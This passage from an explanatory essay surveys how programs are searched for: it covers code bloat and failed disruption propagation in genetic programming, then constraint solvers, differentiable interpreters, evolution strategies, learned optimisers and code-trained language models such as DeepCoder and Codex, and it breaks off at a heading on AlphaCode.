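Earlier work by Riccardo Poli had reached 22 inputs, according to Langdon's bibliography. In *Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes*, Poli, Page and Langdon describe a method for parity problems of this kind. It combines a crossover operator based on their theoretical work, a much faster way to score true-or-false programs, and several interacting subpopulations on separate processors. So GP can solve large parity problems, but it took people who understood the problem well enough to redesign the search around it.

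## Why do evolved programs grow long and stop improving?

Rare solutions and uninformative scores limit GP from the first generation. Another problem develops later, as programs grow. Most of the added code does nothing, and changes to a program become less likely to affect its output.

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let GP keep running after it had solved the six-bit multiplexer, a smaller version of the 11-bit problem. In a typical run, all 500 programs in the population had a perfect score by generation 312, but they kept growing. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. GP researchers call growth without a matching gain in fitness "bloat". It uses up memory and computing time and makes the programs hard to read.

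### Where the extra code comes from

One explanation is that any given behaviour has more long versions than short ones. In the toy language from the first section, which has three operators and the leaves x and 1, x² + x can be computed by six programs with two operators and 56 with three. Once a population stops finding better programs, selection mostly keeps children that are as good as their parents. Most equally good programs are longer, so the population drifts towards greater length. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) credits this argument to Langdon and Poli. It also cites earlier work by Walter Tackett, who found that programs grow faster under stronger selection and don't bloat at all when the system ignores fitness.

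Another explanation is that useless code protects a program's children from damage. In the program with 15,495 instructions, a random crossover point would land on one of the 111 useful instructions only about 0.7% of the time, so nearly all children would work as well as their parent. A shorter program with the same useful code would have more damaged children. In one of Langdon's multiplexer runs, 90% of the damaged children of perfect parents had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. These children tended to be small, and selection removed them, so the average size gradually rose.

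In a doctoral dissertation on code growth, Soule found that this protection causes only part of the bloat and attributed the rest to removal bias. A crossover is harmless if the piece it removes contains nothing useful, which is more likely when the piece is small. The piece it inserts can be any size, so harmless crossovers add more code than they remove on average.

Programs can grow even when the variation operators don't favour growth. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) reports that linear GP programs grew steadily even though the operators were as likely to remove instructions as to add them.

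### Keeping programs small

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on size or depth. The user has to set the limit high enough to allow a solution without knowing how large that solution will be. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) describes a system that stores every program as a graph in a fixed number of slots, which limits program size.

Parsimony pressure instead adds a penalty of c points per symbol to a program's error. In the first section's example, the correct program (+ x (* x x)) has five symbols and an error of 0, while the constant 2 has one symbol and an error of 8. With c = 1, the correct program has the lower, better score, 5 against 9, but with c = 3 the constant does, 11 against 15. If c is too small, programs still bloat, and the right value differs from problem to problem. Some systems recalculate c every generation to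 keep the average program size near a target.

Strong size control can also make the population less varied and discard pieces of code that would have been useful later, according to *EvoSpeak* (2025). But in symbolic regression, limiting size has a benefit besides speed. A larger size limit lets the search choose from more formulas, which raises the risk of picking one that fits the training data by accident (*On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, 2026).

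The user can also simplify programs. Banzhaf and Bakurov's method finds subtrees that produce the same outputs on every training example, then replaces the larger subtree with the smaller one. They apply it to copies of the programs, which makes the results readable without affecting evolution. Other systems simplify the programs in the evolving population, which removes bloat but changes the course of the search.

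### How a change disappears

These methods can keep programs small, but a hard problem may need a large program, and large trees are usually deep. A randomly shaped binary tree with n nodes has about √(2πn) levels, so one with 10,000 nodes has about 250. Evolved trees roughly follow the same rule.

A change near the bottom of such a tree has to pass through every operation above it to affect the output. Langdon argues that such changes usually don't reach the output, because most operations lose information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, and you can't tell from the 8 which pair produced it. In the multiplexer runs, each input is true on half of the 64 tests and carries 64 bits of information, one per test. The AND of two different inputs is true on only a quarter of the tests and carries about 52 bits.

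If a change doesn't alter an operation's result, nothing further up the tree changes either. This is called failed disruption propagation. When it happens on every test, the changed program gets the same score as the original, so selection can't favour either one.

Multiplication by zero is the simplest case. Consider the tree (+ J (* (− J J) (+ J 2))) on a test where the input J is 5:

1. The inner addition gives 5 + 2 = 7. Suppose a mutation turns this into 8.
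2. The subtraction beside it gives 5 − 5 = 0.
3. The multiplication used to give 0 × 7 and now gives 0 × 8. The result is 0 either way.
4. The addition at the root gives 5 + 0 = 5, as before.

Replacing the 7 with a million would make no difference. Since J − J is zero for every input, no test could detect a change to the subtree (+ J 2). If the tree multiplied by J instead of J − J, the change would fail to affect the output only on the test where J is 0.

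### The Fibonacci experiment

*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measures how often this happens on a task from Koza's 1992 book. Given a position J from 0 to 19, a program must return the number at that position in the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Programs could use J, the constants 0 to 3, addition, subtraction, multiplication and a function called SRF. SRF takes a position and a default value, and returns the program's own answer for that position if the program has already computed it, or the default otherwise. One short solution is (+ (SRF (− J 1) 1) (SRF (− J 2) 0)), which has 11 symbols.

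Langdon ran GP ten times with a population of 50,000, using only crossover and no limit on size or depth. About 47% of runs with a population this size find a solution within 50 generations, but Langdon let these ten continue to generation 1,000 so that the trees would grow deep. The experiment used one tree from each run. These trees had 771 to 131,159 nodes and were 33 to 663 levels deep, and five of them solved the task perfectly.

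The ten trees had 487,186 nodes in total. For every node and each of the 20 tests, Langdon replaced the value computed at that node with a random 32-bit integer, then recalculated everything above it. Of these 9,743,720 injected errors, 99.7% left the test output unchanged. Only about 1,400 nodes could affect the output on even one test. The largest tree was 170 times the size of the smallest but had less than three times as many of these nodes, around 160 compared with 58.

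The share of errors that survived fell exponentially with the number of levels they had to pass through. Depending on the tree, the share left after d levels was roughly between e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5), so each level stopped 18% to 28% of the errors that reached it. At those rates, 14 to 23 levels reduce the number of surviving errors a hundredfold.

Langdon also repeated the experiment with the smallest possible error, adding 1 to each value instead of replacing it, and got nearly the same results. Of the small errors that stopped at the same place on all 20 tests, 20% stopped at a multiplication by zero and the rest at an SRF, nearly always because the SRF returned its default value both before and after the change. Neither mechanism depends much on the error's size. Langdon concludes that once code is nested more than five to seven levels deep, most individual crossovers and mutations have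 no visible effect.

The 99.7% figure describes extreme cases, since most users would stop a run at the first solution and limit the size of the programs. The rate of loss per level is more informative, but it depends on the operations. Langdon (2021) found that, with a mixture of the four arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, it took about 100 operations on average to hide a change from the tests. Langdon (2023) reports that such trees evolve best at depths of 10 to 100 levels. The Fibonacci trees had also evolved for a thousand generations under selection that favours protected code, so evolution probably accounts for part of the loss.

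### A million generations

If most changes have no effect, evolution should slow down as programs grow. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) tested this with runs of up to a million generations. The programs had to match the formula x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, and the largest reached almost 400 million instructions. In later runs, reported in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022), programs grew past two billion instructions.

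Failed disruption propagation helped make such long runs practical. Langdon's newer software compares a child's values with its parent's, working upwards from the changed part, and stops once they match. In the Fibonacci runs, it executed only 2.9% of the instructions by generation 1,000.

In the 2019 runs, improvement slowed but didn't stop. With a population of 4,000 programs, ten runs lasted about 2,300 to 11,750 generations, and each found between 389 and 3,583 successive improvements, but these became smaller and rarer. Smaller populations did much worse. With 48 programs, none of the 11 runs solved the problem, and seven improved in only 3 to 30 generations. One run still found an improvement in generation 752,071, in a program with 13 million nodes.

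Most of the late improvements in the larger populations were refinements to a formula that was already close to the target. Nine of the ten runs with 4,000 programs ended within 0.01 of the correct value at all 48 points. An error measured in decimals can always shrink a little further, whereas a multiplexer program can get only 65 scores, from 0 to 64. The long runs therefore show that evolution can keep refining a formula inside an enormous program, but they provide little evidence that it could add a missing loop to one.

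Bloat can also stop once programs become long enough. Suppose a program has S instructions, C of which are useful, and each generation has N children. A random crossover hits useful code with probability C/S, so the expected number of hits per generation is N × C/S, which falls below one when S exceeds N × C. After that, all the programs in a generation often have the same fitness, so selection has no effect and program size rises and falls at random. For the multiplexer runs with 500 programs and about 497 useful instructions in each, this threshold is about 250,000 instructions. For a population of 50, it would be about 25,000. In Langdon's extended runs with 50 programs, the median of the average program size was about 42,500.

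A newer experiment complicates the explanation. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) spent 100,000 generations evolving lists of up to 4 million instructions to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The long programs again withstood most crossovers and mutations, and the runs typically found hundreds of improvements in their later stages. But almost all the instructions only moved information between memory locations without losing any, so the loss must happen at a few instructions, whereas the Fibonacci trees lost a little at every step.

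### Can robustness help?

Neutral changes, which leave fitness the same, can still be useful because they let a population drift through many versions of a program without losing what already works. One of those versions may be a single step away from an improvement that the original couldn't reach. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* mentions a common belief that inactive code helps by giving the variation operators extra material. Banzhaf and Bakurov compare it to DNA that doesn't code for proteins, some of which controls when genes are active, though biologists once dismissed it as junk.

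This works only if a later change can bring the new material into use. Code beneath a multiplication by zero can drift for thousands of generations, but it affects the program's output only if another change removes the zero or crossover copies the code somewhere active. Robustness can also compete with fitness. Piszcz and Soule, in *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, found that robustness pushed the population in a standard symbolic regression problem away from better but fragile programs towards worse ones that survived variation more reliably. But Langdon (2022), in *Genetic Programming Convergence*, found that fitness continued to improve even when crossover caused almost no disruption.

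Human-written software is robust too. Many small edits to ordinary C and C++ programs change no test result, yet some human-written systems have more than a billion lines of code. So robustness alone can't explain why evolved programs stay small. But programmers can read the code and test each part separately, while GP usually relies on one score at the final output.

Failed disruption propagation also can't explain most of GP's failures on the beginners' benchmarks. A correct Collatz program needs only a few lines, and Push programs aren't the deep arithmetic trees that Langdon studied. Failed propagation better explains why GP can't build up from small programs to large ones just by running longer. Even so, Langdon's *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (2022) says only that it "may be responsible for evolution stagnation".

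### Many shallow programs

Changes made only near the root would be visible in the program's output, but Langdon points out that the code further down could then no longer adapt. In an article for SIGEVOlution (2022), Langdon instead proposes building large systems from many small programs placed side by side, with most of the code within 10 to 100 levels of the environment that tests it. Shared memory or fast connections would carry values between the programs with little processing and therefore little loss of information. An illustration in the article shows 1,300 evolved programs arranged this way, with an average depth of about nine levels.

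By 2024, Langdon was calling this a "mangrove" architecture and comparing it to the way software companies test modules separately, so that an error doesn't have far to travel before a test detects it. But a company's programmers decide what each module should do and write tests for it, whereas a GP system usually has examples only for the whole task. Someone would have to supply the missing tests, or the system would have to find useful intermediate goals itself, as behavioural GP tries to do on a small scale. Langdon's article suggests the architecture but doesn't report a large program evolved with it.

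## Do constraint solvers or gradient descent search programs better?

Genetic programming mostly uses only a program's score, not how the program arrived at its answer. Constraint solvers and gradient descent also use the program's structure. Solvers use logic to rule out many programs at once, and gradient descent uses calculus to work out how to adjust every part of a program together. Solvers did much better on small programs. Gradient descent became the more important method through training neural networks, but it has rarely worked well on source code itself.

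### Enumeration and constraint solving

The simplest search tries every program in order of size until one passes all the tests. It can save work by keeping only one program for each function. In the first section's toy language, the 12 programs with one operator compute only seven functions besides x and 1, so the search has to try 84 programs with two operators instead of 144. One of the 84 computes x² + x. The saving grows with program size, but the number of different functions still grows exponentially.

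A constraint solver can search for a program without trying complete programs one at a time. Armando Solar-Lezama's system Sketch lets a person write part of a program and leave holes for unknown whole numbers. *TERPRET* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a hole h that must satisfy h × x = x + x + x for every x, which Sketch fills with 3. A hole can also select an operation (0 for +, 1 for −, 2 for × and so on), so holes can stand for almost any missing part of a program.

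Sketch alternates between proposing values for the holes and looking for an input on which the resulting program fails. Suppose the target is x² + x and the partial program is ax² + bx, where a and b are holes that range from 0 to 9:

1. Sketch starts with the input 0, where any values work, and proposes a = 0 and b = 0.
2. The check finds that this program fails on the input 1, where the output should be 2. From now on, a + b must equal 2.
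3. Sketch proposes a = 0 and b = 2. The check finds a failure on the input 2, where the output should be 6, so 4a + 2b must equal 6 as well.
4. Only a = 1 and b = 1 satisfy both equations, and the check finds no more failures.

The input 1 cut the 100 possible programs to three, and the input 2 cut them to one. In GP, failing a test only worsens a program's score, whereas here each failure excludes every program that would fail in the same way, including those the system never ran.

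An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, which can include arithmetic. To use one for program synthesis, Gaunt and colleagues unroll each loop to a fixed number of steps and turn every statement into a constraint, with the program's instructions as the unknowns. When the instructions chosen so far lead to a contradiction, a modern solver records which of them conflict and avoids every other program that combines them.

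The formula grows with every example and every step of execution, which limits the method. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) describes using an SMT solver to find the best-scoring program for a set of recorded behaviours. The system used binary search, first checking whether any program scored at least 1/2, then trying 3/4 if one did or 1/4 if none did. With three or four recordings, the solver was competitive, but it became far slower with more, and the researchers wanted to use hundreds or thousands.

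### Why FlashFill worked

Gaunt and colleagues call Excel's FlashFill perhaps the most visible success in learning programs from examples. Programs in its domain-specific language mostly join pieces of text. Each piece is either a constant or a copy of part of the input, which the program locates by a pattern such as "the last word".

This lets FlashFill work backwards from the output. "Smith, J." has nine characters, so it contains 45 different stretches of text, from single characters to the whole string. FlashFill works out every way to produce each stretch from the input "John Smith". For example, "Smith" could be the last word, everything after the space, or a constant. There are 256 ways to divide the output into pieces, but all of them use the same 45 stretches, so FlashFill solves 45 small problems and combines the answers.

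A second example, such as "Ada Lovelace" with the output "Lovelace, A.", rules out every program that doesn't fit both examples, including those that always print a J. Many programs usually remain, so FlashFill ranks them and picks one likely to suit the user.

Working backwards is practical because joining text loses little information. A nine-character string splits into two non-empty parts in only eight ways. Addition loses far more, since infinitely many pairs of integers add up to 8. Loops are even harder to reverse. FlashFill's language avoids most of these difficulties by leaving out general arithmetic, so it can't express a program like Collatz Numbers.

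### How to make a program differentiable

A differentiable interpreter creates a slope between instructions such as + and × by replacing each choice with a probability distribution. Suppose a program applies one unknown instruction, + or ×, to the numbers 3 and 3, and the output should be 6:

1. Each instruction starts with a probability of 0.5.
2. The interpreter runs both. The output is 6 with probability 0.5 and 9 with probability 0.5.
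3. The error is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct output, which is about 0.69.
4. The slope of the error shows that + should become more likely. One step of gradient descent can raise its probability to 0.73, which reduces the error to 0.31.
5. After enough steps, the probability of + is close to 1, and a person can read off the program.

In a longer program, the next instruction would receive a mixture of 6 and 9 and compute with both. The final error then depends smoothly on every probability in the program.

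Tracking these mixtures exactly would require following every combination of choices, which amounts to enumerating all the programs. Gaunt and colleagues' interpreter instead stores separate probabilities for each variable and treats the variables as independent. This assumption can be badly wrong. If two variables are copies of the same unknown bit, they always agree, but their separate probabilities imply that they differ half the time.

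Other researchers built similar systems around the same time. In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2016), a person writes most of a program in the language Forth, and gradient descent trains small neural networks to fill the gaps. *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (2016) studies how to design a programming language so that gradient descent works better. It also contrasts such interpreters with neural networks that have an external memory and select each operation as they run. Those networks can learn to carry out a procedure but produce no source code to read.

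### Twelve small tasks

Gaunt and colleagues built TerpreT to compare search methods on the same problems. A user describes a simple computer and gives input-output examples. TerpreT translates the description for gradient descent, an SMT solver, Sketch or a linear programming solver, which finds numbers that satisfy linear constraints. The twelve tasks included inverting a string of bits, adding binary numbers with logic gates, and finding a given item in a linked list, where each item stores the location of the next.

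Each solver had one attempt of up to four hours per task. On most tasks, gradient descent had 2,400 runs, with 20 random starts at each of 120 settings. The table counts a task as solved by gradient descent if any run at the best settings succeeded.

| Type of computer | Tasks | Gradient descent | Linear programming | SMT solver | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
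| Logic circuit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks of code with jumps between them | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Assembly-like language | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Gradient descent was unreliable even on some of the tasks it solved. On subtracting 1 from a binary number, it succeeded in 25% of runs at the best settings and 2% on average, while Sketch solved the task in 3.3 seconds. One circuit task was to find a full adder, which adds three bits, among the roughly 10¹³ circuits of the allowed size. The SMT solver found one in 1.9 seconds and Sketch in 3.5, but none of the 2,400 gradient descent runs did. When Gaunt and colleagues repeated those runs with five times as many steps, three succeeded.

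The programming language also made a large difference. On the computer with blocks of code, the linked-list task had about 10³³ possible programs, and Sketch needed 92 minutes. Sketch took only 17 seconds with the assembly-like language, which could express the same programs but favoured code that runs straight through.

The results are strong evidence that making a small program differentiable doesn't make it easy to find. They don't show that Sketch could write ordinary software, because the tasks were tiny and all four methods failed on a harder one that Gaunt and colleagues also set. The comparison didn't include GP.

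### How gradient descent gets stuck

A simpler problem, the parity chain, shows what goes wrong. It has K bits in a ring. The first bit is 0, and the examples require each bit to equal its neighbours, so every bit must be 0. A solver can deduce this one bit at a time around the ring.

Gradient descent starts from random probabilities, and different stretches of the ring can settle on different values. Suppose one bit is certainly 0, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the third is certainly 1. Making the middle bit more likely to be 0 would improve its match with one neighbour and worsen its match with the other by the same amount. Changing the third bit doesn't help either, because it matches the evenly split middle bit half the time whatever its value. The slope is zero for all three bits, although the answer is wrong.

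Gaunt and colleagues prove that the number of these dead ends is at least 2 to the power (K − 1)/2, which is about 46,000 for a ring of 32 bits. They also measured how often gradient descent found the correct answer:

| Number of bits | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tuning | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of 100 settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
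| Average over the 100 settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The tuned runs used tricks such as adding random noise to the slopes. These helped a great deal on medium-sized rings, but only at settings that took a long search to find. (Gaunt and colleagues regard the 80% for 64 bits as an anomaly.)

Gradient descent also did better when it had more gates and wires than it needed. It built a NAND gate in 36% of runs with the minimum of two gates and two wires, and in 60% with three of each. The full adder also became easier with extra gates and wires, whereas larger problems generally slowed the constraint solvers down. The main comparison gave gradient descent only the minimum for the full adder, so it probably understated how well the method could do on that problem.

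Gaunt and colleagues took this idea from research on neural networks, which suggests that true dead ends become rarer as the number of adjustable values grows. A point that is flat in some directions usually slopes down in another. Large neural networks have millions or billions of adjustable values, far more than any of these circuits.

### One score or a billion slopes

Gradient descent also gets much more information from each run of a network than GP gets from each run of a program. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) describes the evaluation bottleneck in general terms. If a score can take k different values, one evaluation gives at most log₂ k bits of information, so finding one particular candidate among S possibilities takes at least about log₂ S / log₂ k evaluations.

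Tournament selection uses less information than this, because it depends only on how programs rank. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) points out that ranking m candidates gives at most log₂(m!) bits. For 1,000 programs, that is about 8,500 bits, or 8.5 per program.

For small programs, this limit isn't the main obstacle. Picking out one of the 10¹³ full-adder circuits takes about 43 bits. A score from 0 to 8 gives up to 3.2 bits, so 14 well-chosen evaluations would be enough in theory. In practice, uninformative and deceptive scores make the search much harder. For a network with a billion 8-bit weights, the limit is more serious. Identifying one exact setting from 32-bit scores would take at least 250 million evaluations. (Many settings work about equally well, so training doesn't need to find one in particular.)

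Gradient descent avoids this limit by computing a slope for every weight at once. Take a network with two weights, a = 2 and b = 3, that multiplies its input by a and then by b. For the input 1, the intermediate value is 2 and the output is 6. If the output should be 10, the squared error is 16, and the calculation runs backwards:

1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8.
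2. Multiplying by the intermediate value gives the slope for b, −8 × 2 = −16.
3. Multiplying the −8 by b instead gives the slope for the intermediate value, −8 × 3 = −24.
4. Multiplying that by the input gives the slope for a, −24 × 1 = −24.

This backward pass is called backpropagation. Each step reuses the result of an earlier one, so finding all the slopes takes only a few times as much computation as running the network forwards, even with a billion weights. Measuring the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a billion separate runs.

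Slopes can't be the whole explanation, because gradient descent also had a slope for every probability in the parity chain and still got stuck. It also matters that large networks change smoothly and fairly simply. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports that very large networks, when set up in standard ways, behave almost linearly in their weights. Small improvements to different weights then roughly add up, as in Stimpson's easy problem, where evolution could get ten numbers right one at a time. In a program, by contrast, changing one instruction can make every other instruction useless.

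### Evolution can train networks too

Sarkar and colleagues also showed that a search can train a language model using only one score per candidate. Their method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of a network, adds a different random change to the weights of each, and scores them. It then moves the original weights in the direction of the changes that scored well.

Evolution trained a small language model from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per step. The model scored 3.40 bits per byte on new text (lower is better), against 3.58 for a different kind of network trained by backpropagation. The comparison slightly favours evolution, because the other network used plain gradient descent, and language models normally train better with optimisers such as AdamW. Still, the result rules out the idea that evolution fails simply because it gets only one score per candidate.

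Evolution strategies are also closely related to gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the evolution strategies update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the random changes shrink fast enough. The method is thus a compute-intensive way to estimate gradients in a space that has them, whereas GP searches source code, which usually has none. The choice of search space seems to matter at least as much as whether the search uses backpropagation.

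### Optimisers stored as weights

A neural network can also be an algorithm for training other networks. A learned optimiser does the same job as Lion, but with a small neural network instead of a few lines of code. For each weight in the network being trained, it takes the current gradient and some running averages, then outputs how far to move the weight and in which direction.

Researchers train the optimiser by using it to train many small networks and adjusting its weights so that the networks' errors fall faster. Backpropagating through thousands of training steps is difficult because the slopes can explode or shrink to almost nothing. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that the field has therefore turned to evolution strategies, which estimate the slopes from the scores of slightly altered optimisers.

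Early learned optimisers took enormous amounts of computation to train. VeLO used 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, and failed on networks with more than 600 million weights. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes an optimiser trained in only 4.5 GPU hours, on four simple image-recognition tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images. It outperformed a well-tuned AdamW at training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks it was trained on.

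Huang and colleagues improved this optimiser using less than seven GPU hours. They restarted some practice runs from late stages, where learned optimisers tend to fail, and at first had the optimiser imitate a human-designed one. The improved optimiser beat AdamW on every task they tested. It also beat Muon, a strong human-designed optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports another learned optimiser that matched Adam, a close relative of AdamW, on the language model BERT-Base, although Adam still handled the model's input and output layers in that test.

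These systems rely on a lot of human design. Celo2 applies an operation borrowed from Muon to its learned network's output, and the user still chooses the step size. But the learned part works on networks very different from those it was trained on, which few evolved programs have managed.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. People normally write the rule that updates the agent from this experience. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a rule that is itself a neural network.

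The rule is a network that reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict next time. The agent updates itself towards these targets. The system then backpropagates through the updates to calculate how each of the rule's weights affected the agent's later rewards, and adjusts the weights to increase those rewards. Many agents use the same rule to learn in different games at the same time. Some of their predictions have no predefined meaning, so the rule can determine what they represent. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions came to carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

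The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. It also worked on sets of games it hadn't been trained on, with different displays and controls. Disco103 learned from 103 environments. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that the rule improved with more varied games and more experience. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

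Gaspard also compared Disco103 with DQN, an established method designed by people, on six tasks using small networks. DQN scored higher on four of them. On a lunar-landing task, DQN averaged 188 points and Disco103 averaged 94, while on the Atari game Qbert, Disco103 scored 874 and DQN scored 409. The agents received the Atari games' memory as input instead of images, and had much less time to learn than those in the original evaluation. The test therefore measures how well the rule works in unfamiliar conditions more than it measures the rule's best performance.

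Gaspard trained another rule from scratch on 16 randomly generated games, using about 616 GPU hours. Agents trained with this rule did better than agents trained with its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, but they scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks. The rule came from a single training run with much less experience than DiscoRL had.

DiscoRL is a more ambitious algorithm than anything GP produced on the beginners' benchmarks, but nobody can read it line by line. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes Disco103's update machinery as an uninspected black box. Gradient descent overtook GP by training networks like these, while attempts to use it to adjust source code directly stayed small. It can also train a network that outputs source code, which is how language models learned to program.

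## What does a model trained on human code add to the search?

GP starts every problem from scratch. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) points out that differentiable interpreters do too, because solving many problems with them doesn't help with the next one. A model trained on a large body of programs gives every search a better prior, under which useful programs are already fairly likely.

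### How much is a good prior worth?

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers often convert these probabilities to bits of surprise, which can be added instead of multiplied. A token with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/2 means one bit and 1/8 means three. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) measures how repetitive a text is by its average surprise per token. If a program's surprise totals S bits, the model produces it about once in 2^S samples.

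Suppose the only correct program has 30 tokens, each chosen from 40 symbols. Random typing would need about 40³⁰ attempts, or 10⁴⁸, to find it. Now suppose a model assigns the correct program an average surprisal of half a bit per token. The total is 15 bits, so the model would need about 2¹⁵ samples, or 33,000.

The half bit is a made-up figure for illustration. In real code, surprise varies from token to token. A closing bracket is often nearly certain, while the choice of an operation may not be. For example, 25 of the 30 tokens could be almost certain and the other five could each have a probability of 1/8. The chance of getting all five right is then 1 in 8⁵, which is also about 1 in 33,000.

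| Average surprise per token | Samples for 30 tokens | Samples for 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 bits (40 equally likely symbols) | 10⁴⁸ | 10⁹⁶ |
| 1 bit | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| 0.5 bits | 33,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.25 bits | 180 | 33,000 |

The number of samples needed to find a program still grows exponentially with the program's length. But with the same number of samples, a model with a surprisal of half a bit per token can find programs over ten times as long as random typing can.

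This calculation exaggerates the advantage over GP. Most of the 10⁴⁸ strings aren't valid programs, and GP never tries those. Selection also makes evolution more efficient than random sampling on hard problems. And many different programs compute the same function, since renaming a variable or reversing an addition doesn't change the result. If there were 1,000 correct versions with 15 bits of surprise each, one sample in 33 would be correct. Random generation benefits from these duplicates too, so the fair comparison is between the total probabilities each method gives to all correct programs. For a random generator, that total is what Stimpson called the density of working programs, and a trained model's total is higher.

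Code suits this approach because it is so repetitive. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, found that their models predicted code better than similar models predicted ordinary language, and attribute this to strict syntax, standard templates and common idioms. The repetition also means that extra code teaches a model less that is new. At one fixed training budget, the best of three models had trained on 150 tokens per weight, whereas a standard rule for ordinary language recommends about 20. (The model that followed the standard rule was only about 1% worse.)

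### DeepCoder: predicting which operations to try

Balog and colleagues used a neural network to guide an existing search instead of having it write whole programs. Their programs are short sequences of operations on lists of numbers. One of them keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. Given a list that contains −17, −3, −5, −9 and −8 among other numbers, it returns −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. A person could guess several of the operations from the output, which has only negative multiples of 4 in decreasing order. The network learns to use similar clues:

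1. The system generates a large number of short programs and runs them to produce input-output examples.
2. The network learns to predict, from five examples, which of 34 functions the program contains.
3. For a new problem, the system ranks the functions by predicted probability and searches only programs made from the most likely ones.
4. If that fails, it adds the next most likely function and searches again.

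Balog and colleagues assume that searching for a program of T steps built from C functions takes work proportional to Cᵀ. Cutting 34 functions to 10 would then make a five-step search about 450 times smaller. A prediction that leaves out a needed function slows the search, but the search can still succeed once it adds that function.

For programs of three steps, enumeration needed a time limit of 861 milliseconds per problem to solve 60% of the test problems, but only 27 milliseconds with the network's predictions. Sketch, the constraint-based system from the previous section, needed over 1,000 seconds per problem to solve 20% without the predictions and 2.1 seconds with them. Depth-first search, which used the predictions less effectively, became only 3 to 15 times faster.

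DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming competitions, and its language had no explicit loops. When Balog and colleagues trained a network to write the whole program token by token, it matched the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. DeepCoder shows that learning from one problem can help with the next, but its training programs were machine-generated, so its prior contained little about how people write software. Balog and colleagues hoped to add problem descriptions in words and better models of source code.

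### Codex: one sample or a hundred

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that they wrote by hand because solutions to most published problems might already be in the training data. Each problem gives the start of a Python function and a description in English, often with examples.

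The largest version of Codex, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 samples per problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of the problems.

The success rate varied greatly between problems. A sample had a 90% chance of correctly adding 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance of correctly adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance of correctly undoing a simple text encoding. At 0.5%, a user would need about 200 samples on average to get a correct program. That probability includes every correct version of the program and is equivalent to 7.6 bits of surprise.

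Chen and colleagues also measured how Codex's success rate falls as programs get longer. They chained together simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character, and described the whole chain in English. Each additional operation made a correct sample two to three times rarer, or 1 to 1.6 bits. They note that a person who can write a chain of two operations should manage a chain of any length. The number of samples Codex needed still grew exponentially with program length, but far more slowly than in a search where each extra statement makes solutions ten times rarer.

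Tests make it practical to draw many samples. On a different set of problems, each with three examples in its description, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per problem and kept those that passed the examples. On introductory problems, a random sample was correct 4% of the time, while a sample that passed the examples was correct 23% of the time. On competition problems, the figures were 0.02% and 3%.

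### AlphaCode: a million samples

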